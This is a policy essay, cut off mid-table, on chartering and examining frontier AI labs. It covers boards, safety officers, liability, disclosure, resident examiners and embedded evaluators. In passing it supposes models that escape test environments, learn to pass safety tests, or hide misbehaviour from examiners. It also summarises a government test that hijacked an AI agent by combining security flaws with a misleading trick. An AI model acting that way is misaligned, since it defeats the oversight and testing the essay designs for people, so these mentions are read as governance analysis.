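A purpose clause can limit a company's business or set its directors' priorities. Comsat's clause formally limited its business, but the company later bought control of a basketball team, the Denver Nuggets. U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* authorised Comsat to build and run a satellite system, and also allowed related activities "not specifically named".

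Limiting a lab's business would do little for safety, because the business itself is what creates the danger. The clause needs to set priorities. Here is a vague version:

> The company shall develop AI responsibly and for the benefit of humanity.

Suppose tests show that a lab's new model can break out of its test environment. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so the directors vote to continue training. If the authority sued, the directors would argue that humanity is better off with a careful lab in the lead. A judge would have no standard for rejecting that argument and would probably check only that the directors had considered the matter honestly.

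Here is an enforceable version:

> The company shall not train a model further or release it until the company has completed the tests in Schedule A. If those tests show that the model can escape the company's control, the company shall do neither until an independent tester certifies that the company's safeguards contain the model. Directors shall put these duties ahead of shareholders' returns. The authority or a state attorney general may ask a court to order compliance.

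Now the judge can ask whether the lab ran the tests, what they showed and whether a certificate exists. If there is no certificate, the judge can order the lab to stop, so the lab cannot avoid the rule by not testing.

The enforceable version misses any danger that the schedule leaves out, and the schedule will soon be out of date unless the authority can revise it. A lab might also train its models to pass the listed tests. Congress could include both versions, using the broad one to guide the authority when it revises the schedule and the narrow one as the rule that courts enforce.

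The purpose clause should bind every director. In *Lebron*, a case about Amtrak, Justice Antonin Scalia contrasted Amtrak, whose public directors had duties besides profit, with the freight railway Conrail, whose federal directors had to run the company for its shareholders. Froomkin (1995), in *Reinventing the Government Corporation*, objects that this contrast wrongly implies that directors chosen by private shareholders might not have to serve the charter's public purpose.

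### Directors' duties and who may sue

Delaware law already requires directors to try to monitor serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. A charter could make the duty more precise by requiring a lab's board to review every serious safety incident and record its response.

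A shareholder brought the Blue Bell case, and damages in such a suit go to the company, not to the victims' families. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) also leave enforcement of the balancing duty to shareholders. If a charter gave only the authority the right to sue, a captured authority could make the duty meaningless by not suing. If it gave everyone that right, a competitor could pay for a suit to delay a model.

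State attorneys general are a reasonable second enforcer, since they answer to different voters and several have already sued a lab. Shareholders could keep the rights they have now. In most cases the remedy should be a court order instead of damages from directors, because capable people might refuse to serve if an honest mistake could bankrupt them. But directors who knowingly break a safety duty or hide evidence of danger should be personally liable.

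### Public directors at Comsat and elsewhere

Rep. Jayapal would reserve three board seats, including one for a union representative, but has not specified who would fill them. Congress has tried several methods of filling board seats. *Should Requirements with Respect to the Selection of Reserve Bank Directors* (Hackley 1970) describes the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, and Froomkin describes the board of Sallie Mae, a federally chartered company that supported student lending. German law reserves seats for employees on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers.

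| Organisation | Reserved seats | Who fills them | Who fills the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat, under the 1962 law | 3 of 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Communications carriers elect 6 and other shareholders elect 6 |
| Each Federal Reserve Bank | 3 of 9 | The Federal Reserve Board | Member banks |
| Sallie Mae, for many years | 7 of 21 | The president | Educational institutions elect 7 and financial institutions elect 7 |
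| German companies with more than 500 and up to 2,000 employees | One-third | Employees | Shareholders |
| Most German companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half | Employees, with some seats for union nominees | Shareholders, whose side normally controls the chair's casting vote |

Telephone companies such as AT&T were customers of Comsat and also owned many of its shares. Congress therefore limited carriers together to half the voting shares and barred each carrier from voting for more than three directors. Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, expected the president's three directors to hold the balance of power between the carriers and the other shareholders.

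These directors had no special powers, however. The attorney general concluded that they held private offices. The Supreme Court had earlier held, in a case about the Union Pacific Railroad, that government directors had "the same powers as the other directors and no more". With three of the fifteen votes, they could change an outcome only when the other twelve directors were almost evenly divided.

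Who filled the public seats also mattered. In 1975 the president reappointed Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors, to one of them (White House, 1975). Donner knew how to run a large company, but a president who picks retired executives for public seats may get a board much like one that shareholders would choose.

Joseph Charyk, Comsat's former president, recalled that when the company considered entering the domestic market, the carriers' directors abstained from detailed discussions of how to do it. A simple conflict-of-interest rule may therefore have done more than the public directors to keep AT&T out of that decision.

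The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more power over Comsat than the public directors did. It set rates, decided which carriers could own shares and approved borrowing. In July 1963 it approved a $600,000 loan but reserved $500,000 of it for research and design, and Comsat complained that the FCC was doing the directors' job. About two decades later, an FCC report recommended adding a government representative to Comsat's delegations to international satellite organisations, to represent the public interest. This suggests that the FCC did not think three public directors were enough, though commissioner James Quello doubted that the representative was necessary.

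Comsat never posed a danger like that of frontier AI, so its record cannot show how public directors would respond to such a danger. But the record suggests that a few public directors without extra powers are a poor substitute for a regulator. Froomkin also reports evidence that private directors at more than one federal corporation shut the president's appointees out of key decisions.

Public directors may also face conflicting duties. Young Conaway's *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* (2017) argues that a government representative on a board has to reconcile social goals with shareholders' interest in profit. Directors nominated by unions have a similar problem. In its 1994 guidebook, quoted by the law firm Honigman, the American Bar Association told them to use independent judgment for the benefit of the company and all its shareholders. But Honigman notes that people usually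 expect such directors to represent whoever chose them.

A charter could resolve much of this by giving reserved directors specific rights that would be useful even to a director who always lost the vote. These directors could put a safety question on the board's agenda, see any test result and report a danger to the authority without breaching confidentiality. There is a precedent for reporting to the government, since the Union Pacific's government directors had to report to the interior secretary.

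### What worker directors changed in Germany

The best evidence on worker directors comes from a change in German law. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, but kept the rule for most existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies formed shortly before and after the change. They found no effect on wages, and the companies with worker directors invested, if anything, more than the others.

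Results for boards with equal representation are less favourable to shareholders. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that shares of companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third. But the one-half rule applies to larger companies, which may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the 1994 change. Fauver and Fuerst (2006) found that a moderate share of worker directors could raise a company's value, especially in industries that need close coordination.

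So a union seat would probably not ruin a lab, but none of these studies tested whether worker directors prevent disasters. Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Employees and the state of Lower Saxony together held 12 of the 20 seats on its supervisory board while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Those directors apparently did not know about the cheating, which American regulators exposed in 2015.

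Workers at an AI lab may know about a danger sooner than Volkswagen's directors did, because many of them build and test the models. But many also own shares in the company, and a delay could cost them a lot of money. A charter could require staff to elect a director to represent them by secret ballot and bar that director from holding shares, though colleagues with shares would still vote.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

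On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the business, so the directors had the formal authority to remove him without investors' consent.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed too. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the four kept a seat.

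The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anybody stay, and without staff or computing power they would have controlled a company that could no longer build models. They also weakened their position by giving staff and investors little warning and almost no explanation. Better preparation might have saved the decision, so the crisis does not prove that a board can never overrule a popular founder.

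The episode was not a clear test of a safety decision, either. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, and that they had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Lau and colleagues describe a similar dispute in November 2026 at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use. In their account, chief executive Jensen Huang resigned as the board reportedly prepared to remove him over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. They write that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. A charter that strengthens a board against investors will not necessarily protect it from the president.

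Congress cannot force researchers to stay at a lab, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. But a mandatory charter would weaken the threat to leave. If Microsoft had needed a charter with the same safety terms, OpenAI's staff could not have escaped those terms by moving there. This is one of the better arguments for binding every frontier lab instead of relying on each company's own structure.

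The charter could also bar suppliers from cutting off a lab's computing power because the lab's board paused a model. The board should have its own lawyers and a small technical staff, and it should have to promptly publish its reasons for any safety decision. Directors would then have less excuse for staying silent, which hurt OpenAI's board.

### A protected safety officer

An independent safety officer who reports to the board, as Jayapal proposes, could give directors information that the chief executive might prefer to hold back. The officer would not be very independent if the chief executive could dismiss them or set their pay. European data-protection law is a useful model. It forbids companies from dismissing or penalising data-protection officers for doing their job, and requires these officers to report to the highest level of management.

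A lab's charter could require the independent directors' approval, by vote, to hire or dismiss the officer, and could require the lab to notify the authority in writing before a dismissal. It could also ban paying the officer in company shares, so that the officer would not lose money by delaying a release.

The officer also needs some power to act. A right to advise may be too weak because managers can ignore advice, while a permanent veto would let one cautious or mistaken person close a lab. It seems best to let the officer stop a training run or release for 14 days, after which the board would have to end or extend the pause. If the board ended it, the directors would have to send the authority a signed statement of their reasons.

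### Limits on profit and control

OpenAI's former profit cap shows one way to reduce the incentive to take risks. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment. Any return above $1 billion goes to a charity, so the investor gains nothing by gambling to turn $1 billion into $5 billion. But the cap has no effect until the return gets close to $1 billion, and by then a lab may already have taken its worst risks. A lower cap would affect behaviour earlier but make it harder to raise money.

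Limits on voting power work immediately. Apart from the carriers, no Comsat shareholder or affiliated group could own more than 10% of the voting shares. A similar cap on votes would end Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta and Elon Musk's control of SpaceX. It would also weaken founders who might resist investors' demands for a risky release. A narrower clause would let founders keep their votes on ordinary business but bar them from dismissing the safety officer or removing a director for delaying a model.

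Sallie Mae's history gives some support for protecting a cautious board from shareholders. No single investor could control its 21 seats, so it had little reason to fear a hostile takeover. Froomkin suggests this may explain why its managers avoided risk for so long. Protection from shareholders can also make managers lazy or unaccountable, but at a frontier lab some extra caution would be worth a loss of efficiency.

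The choice of owners also matters. Congress let farmers who borrowed from the Farm Credit System own its lenders, and Froomkin notes that some people blamed the system's insolvency on the easy loans that resulted. A lab owned mainly by its largest customers might face similar pressure to release models early.

### Mergers and other changes of control

A charter should require approval when a lab gets a new controlling owner, merges, or weakens its safety terms. A clause limited to mergers would be easy to avoid. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company, but most of its expertise had moved to Microsoft.

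The clause should therefore also cover the sale or exclusive licensing of a frontier model's weights, and any deal in which another company hires much of the lab's research staff. A threshold such as a quarter of the researchers within six months would exclude ordinary recruitment. The authority should review the deal between the companies, not each person's right to change jobs. If the buyer already has a charter with the same safety terms, the review could be short.

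### Separating AI infrastructure from AI systems

Jayapal's proposed ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems targets a conflict of interest. A cloud company that sells its own models also rents computing power to competing labs. It could give its own models the best chips, charge its competitors more or study how they use its service. If it owns part of a lab, it may also favour that lab over others.

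Amazon has several of these roles at once. It develops its own models, sells access to Anthropic's Claude and owns shares in Anthropic. WTOP News' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

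In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior officials, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). The government restricted the models that week. Amazon had good reason to report a real danger, and as an Anthropic shareholder it stood to lose from the shutdown, so this is not evidence of abuse. But Amazon also sells competing models, which gives it a conflict of interest when it raises concerns about Anthropic's.

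The ban would divide the three largest cloud companies roughly as follows.

| Company | AI infrastructure | AI systems | Shares in other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services and Trainium chips | Nova models | Anthropic |
| Google | Google Cloud and its TPU chips | Gemini models | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Azure and Maia chips | Copilot and its own MAI models | OpenAI |

Google would probably find the split hardest, because it designs its chips and models together and trains Gemini on its own hardware. Microsoft could sell its models and keep Azure, but Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes would probably also make it sell its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft kept its AI systems instead, it would have to give up Azure, Bing and LinkedIn.

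Jayapal argues in a Capitol Forum article that ending the large companies' dominance of AI would let more responsible models emerge. That is possible, since a new lab could rent chips from a cloud company that did not compete with it. But more labs could also mean a faster race and more companies to supervise. The rule has a clearer safety benefit in an emergency, because a cloud company with no shares in a lab would have less to lose by shutting down the lab's computers.

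The rule would also stop labs from owning computing infrastructure. SpaceX would have to give up its Colossus data centres or xAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent all their computing power, which could make them more dependent on cloud companies than they are now. A lab that owns its data centre can also control who enters it. A bill could solve these problems by letting labs own infrastructure for their own use but not rent it to others.

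The effect on funding would vary by lab. Anthropic can sell shares to the public, so it could probably replace Amazon as an investor, although a rushed sale of Amazon's shares would lower the price. OpenAI is still unlisted, so it would find it harder to replace Microsoft's support. A small lab that pays for computing with money from a cloud company might have no alternative.

Labs would still have their computing contracts if these investments ended, and those contracts may be the larger safety problem. A Common Dreams opinion article reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so it would owe some $414 billion even if it stopped training models. Fortune later put all of Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion. The Common Dreams article proposes a power to pause training that no such contract could override.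 A charter could require every new contract to suspend payments during a pause ordered by the authority. Suppliers would charge more for that risk, but a board would no longer have to weigh a safety pause against the cost of idle chips.

If Congress adopts separation, it should consider shareholdings carefully. In 1906 it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced or owned, mainly to stop them from favouring their own coal. Three years later the Supreme Court read the law to allow a railroad to carry coal from a company in which it owned shares. Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes would close a similar loophole.

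Her plan addresses a real competition problem, but there is much less evidence that it would make AI safer. A drafter concerned mainly with safety could start with milder rules that require cloud companies to offer rival labs equal terms, keep their customers' data away from their own model developers, and give up voting rights in labs they supply. Congress could still order a break-up if those rules failed.

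### Insurance, capital and limited liability

The Common Dreams article argues that shareholders' limited liability depends on the assumption that companies can pay for the harm they cause. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance or a compensation fund can pay the victims. No fund could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The article therefore calls for a federal licence, independent tests, insurance and compensation funds before a frontier lab can sell shares to the public.

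The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides for American nuclear accidents whose harm is large but payable. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law generally limits the industry's liability to that amount, so it also protects nuclear companies from the largest claims.

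A similar pool for AI would give labs a reason to report a careless competitor, since they would share the cost of its accidents. Insurers might also inspect labs and charge dangerous ones more. But insurers have little experience on which to base their prices, and there may be too few labs to fund a large pool. Congress could instead require each lab to keep money in reserve, as banks do. The amount should depend on how dangerous the lab's models are, because a small lab with a dangerous model could cause as much harm as Google.

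Making shareholders liable would provide more money to pay for damage. Suppose an Anthropic model caused $5 trillion of damage and the company's assets covered $500 billion. Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at listing, judging by its value and offering price, so the remaining $4.5 trillion would come to $250 a share. An investor who had bought 100 shares for $8,300 would owe another $25,000.

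Investors who might face such bills would care about safety before they bought shares. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) proposed this kind of proportional liability for companies in general in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. But an ordinary pension saver cannot inspect a frontier model, and collecting from millions of people would be slow. Wealthy investors might also sell their shares to funds with few assets for a court to seize.

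Congress has tried a milder version. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed national bank could owe an extra amount up to the face value of their shares. Some states had similar rules. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that banks in those states took less risk in calm years, although the effect disappeared during widespread financial distress. If the same rule used the offering price in place of face value, the buyer of 100 Anthropic shares would owe at most an extra $8,300.

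Damages for a catastrophe cannot deter a company if nobody would survive to collect them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) offers a partial answer, which is to impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. A lab whose agents escaped and did $10 million of damage might then owe far more than that, because the same failure could have killed people. The weakness is that judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen.

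The argument for conditional limited liability is strongest for shareholders who control a lab, because they can demand better safeguards and some can replace the directors. A charter could let ordinary investors keep limited liability and remove it from a controlling shareholder who made the lab break a safety term. If the federal charter only added a permission to a Delaware charter, Congress would have to override Delaware's liability rule explicitly. It should also apply the change only to future conduct, to reduce the risk of takings claims.

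## Monitoring chartered labs and staffing the authority

A lab can break any of its charter's terms unnoticed if nobody outside the lab can see what it does. A charter could require labs to publish more about themselves and to admit government examiners. Publishing costs little, but people who can examine a frontier lab are scarce and expensive.

### What the public could see and do

If the authority published each lab's application and invited comments, as the OCC does for banks, outsiders could point out a weak board or a loophole in the ownership terms while officials could still fix it.

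A hearing at renewal would let the public question a lab's record, and broadcasting offers a precedent. In 1964 the United Church of Christ opposed renewing the licence of WLBT, a Mississippi television station hostile to the civil rights movement. The Federal Communications Commission would not let viewers contest the renewal. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that they could, and in 1969 it overturned the renewal.

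Rep. Jayapal's ten-year charters would make such hearings too rare. If OpenAI had received a charter when it started in December 2015, its first renewal would have come after it had released ChatGPT and restructured twice. The authority could instead hold a public hearing on each lab every two years, without making the charter expire.

Between hearings, each lab could publish a yearly report on how it complied with its charter, including any pause its safety officer ordered and how the board responded. Anyone who suspected a breach could petition the authority to investigate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already accepts similar petitions about nuclear plants and explains its refusals in writing. But it rarely grants what petitioners want, and courts generally will not review its refusals. An AI law could require an answer within 60 days and let state attorneys general challenge a refusal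 in court.

### What labs already disclose

State laws and securities filings cover part of the monitoring. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will require safety plans and incident reports from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

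Securities law requires listed companies to disclose what matters to investors, which might not include a model's escape from a test if it cost the company nothing. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX report on their whole corporate groups, in which the AI lab is only one part. OpenAI does not publish such reports because its shares are not listed.

| Subject | State AI laws | Securities filings | What a charter could add |
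|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers publish it | Only risks that matter to investors | An official judgment on whether the plan is good enough |
| Serious incidents | Developers report them to a state office, which keeps most details private | Only incidents that matter to investors | A public account once the lab has fixed the problem |
| Models used only inside the lab | California receives confidential summaries | Little or nothing | Findings by examiners who have seen the models |
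| Ownership and board | Little or nothing | Detailed, but only for listed companies | The same details for every lab |

A charter would therefore add most at OpenAI, and for work that no lab has released.

### What should stay confidential

A lab should keep some information secret to protect the public, including its model weights, unfixed security flaws and test results that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Customers' conversations should also stay private. Training methods are a harder case, because a competitor could copy them but an evaluator may need them to explain a risk.

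METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, stated its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret.

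An authority could settle such conflicts better than the lab can. The lab would submit a full report and propose redactions, and officials would decide which to accept.

Officials should also check that a lab's public report is no more reassuring than the private version. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Neither statement was false, but readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

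The authority could publish a summary of each examination once the lab has had time to fix any security flaws. Banking law keeps too much secret to serve as a model for this. Regulators publish their formal orders against banks but keep examination reports confidential, so Washington Mutual's depositors could not read the examiners' repeated criticisms of its lending. Secrecy can prevent a run on a bank, but an AI lab has no depositors who might panic.

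### How resident bank examiners work

At the largest national banks, OCC examiners work on site all year. They rely on the visitorial power, which is a chartering authority's power to inspect a company and enforce its charter. They can see all the bank's records and question its staff under oath. The OCC chooses the examiners, and the bank cannot refuse them entry.

The examiner in charge plans each year's work around the bank's main risks. The team reads the reports that managers write for each other, meets the people who run each business, and examines some areas in depth, such as the controls on a trading desk. If the team finds a serious weakness, it tells the bank to fix the problem and later checks that the bank has done so. Every year the team rates the bank and reports to the board. The examiner in charge normally moves to another bank after five years, to keep the relationship from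 becoming too comfortable.

Even a large resident team can miss serious problems. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost $6.2 billion on complex derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that examiners had not followed up when the trades repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits. An AI lab could leave similar gaps in its reports, so examiners should be able to search its systems themselves.

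### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's new evaluators are six METR employees who have desks and computers at the company. In October 2026, Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners but admitted that the parallel was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

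METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's newer evaluators have weaker rights. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish.

In September, Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The pilot OpenAI announced on November 16 gives its four assessors much less access. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

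| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; it cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
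| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, though both can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. This is a useful protection because the committee can halt a release.

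Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her and OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such programmes and that it expects to deepen them. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved.

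Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most important gap for someone drafting a charter. Examiners under a charter would mainly check whether labs follow their own safety rules, and they would not need a lab's invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, and no federal law obliges either company to continue.

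### Whether the government has the money and staff

The federal government's closest equivalent to METR is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The spending package that Congress advanced in January 2026 allowed it up to $10 million for the year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At $300,000 a person, including benefits and overheads, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

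A small government team can find serious problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI could combine them with a trick that misled the agent and take control of it in about half of its attempts. But CAISI did this work under a voluntary agreement and has no power to regulate.

A draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have authorised much more money for CAISI, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to vote to spend it.

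Pay is another obstacle to staffing the authority. The main federal pay scale was capped at about $197,000 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is well placed to hire. In 2024 it had roughly 3,500 employees and income of about $1.2 billion, nearly all of it from fees on banks, and it sets its own pay. But the OCC has been building its staff since 1863, while an AI authority would need experts in its first year.

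### What examining five labs might cost

Suppose the authority put 30 examiners in each of the five leading labs, five times as many as METR has at Anthropic. At each lab, 20 would be specialists in machine learning and computer security, and ten would be lawyers, accountants and experts in corporate governance. A central team would design tests and compare the labs. The salaries below include benefits and are guesses, set well above the federal limit but well below what labs pay.

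| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical examiners | 100 people at $600,000 | $60 million |
| Other examiners | 50 people at $300,000 | $15 million |
| Central team | 50 people at $400,000 | $20 million |
| Computing | $20 million for each lab | $100 million |
| Secure offices and outside experts | $5 million for each lab | $25 million |
| Total | 200 people | $220 million |

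This is 22 times what CAISI could spend in 2026. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so they could pay for it with about 0.2% of their revenue. If the authority put 65 examiners in each lab, as the OCC did at JPMorgan, the total would rise to about $308 million. The computing figure is the least certain, because nobody knows how much testing a thorough examination would need.

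The estimate covers only the leading labs. Jayapal's broader plan might cover about 500 companies worth $1 billion or more. Examining the rest would cost almost another $500 million a year, even at $1 million each, and would spread scarce experts over companies that pose little danger. So the capacity objection is much stronger against her plan than against a charter for a few frontier labs.

### Fees, pay and contractors

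Charter fees could easily cover $220 million, provided that Congress protects the authority from depending on any one lab. Equal shares of $44 million would be unfair, since that is about a tenth of xAI's yearly revenue at its late-2025 rate but a trivial sum for Google. A fee based on spending on AI development would be fairer, since labs that spend more usually have more to examine.

Congress could also exempt the authority from the federal pay scale, as it has done for the OCC. Holding the 100 technical examiners to the scale would save only about $33 million a year, and many of the jobs would probably stay empty. Even a $600,000 salary is far less than many of these examiners could earn at a lab. Still, METR and Apollo recruit specialists without offering lab equity, so some people will accept less money for this work.

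Contractors could start sooner than new civil servants. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge their safety practices every six months. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that competition would reward good verifiers because no lab wants a slow or incompetent one.

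But a lab may also prefer a verifier that asks few difficult questions. The Commerce Department could take away a careless verifier's licence, but it might notice the carelessness only after an accident. It would be safer for the authority to assign and pay the verifiers itself.

There are also very few verifiers to hire. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do it first. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse. Public examiners would have an advantage here because a single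 authority could compare all five labs without passing one lab's methods to another.

### Using AI tools in examinations

AI agents could read far more logs and messages than 30 people can. METR staff needed agents' help when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two of them and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

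Examiners can already use AI agents to find records that deserve a closer look, and these tools will improve. People should then check the original records and a random sample of those the agents dismissed. Examiners should avoid relying on a lab's own model to review that lab, because a model that hides its misbehaviour in training might also hide it in an examination. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, though models trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

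### Problems that money does not solve

Examiners will depend on lab staff for much of what they know, because staff understand how their company trains its models, where it keeps the records and which odd results matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence, so a larger budget would not have given METR a better-informed person to ask.

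Employees must also feel safe talking to examiners. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other OpenAI employees may now hesitate to help evaluators. A charter should give staff a legal right to speak to examiners privately and forbid the lab from punishing them for it.

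The authority would also become a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, including an unsuccessful attempt to reach its internal data, and believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. In 2025 the OCC disclosed a more serious incident, in which hackers had been reading officials' emails, some containing sensitive information about banks' finances. An authority that stored the secrets of five labs would be a much more valuable target for a foreign government. Examiners should therefore inspect weights and training code on the lab's premises and take away only their findings.

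The hardest problem is that nobody has settled how to test whether a lab can control its models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned only to do well on those tests. Evaluators also do not agree on how much access they need. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

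Without settled tests, examiners could still check whether a lab ran the tests its charter required, reported its incidents and kept its agents inside the test environment, but they could not reliably certify that a new model was safe. This is a problem for the enforceable purpose clause suggested earlier, which would stop a lab until an independent tester certified its safeguards. If no tester could honestly do so, the lab would have to wait, perhaps for years, and the authority would face strong pressure to accept a weaker certificate.

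## Enforcing the charter and dividing power with the states

Even if examiners cannot certify that a model is safe, they can discover that a lab skipped a required test or hid an incident. The authority then needs a penalty that fits the breach, because it would usually do nothing if its only option were to close the lab.

### Sanctions in order of severity

Bank regulators have many penalties between those extremes. The table adapts them to AI labs, with harsher penalties requiring stronger proof.

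| Sanction | Who could start it | What they would have to prove | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | The authority | A breach, or a practice likely to cause one | Appeal within 30 days; a judge can suspend an emergency order |
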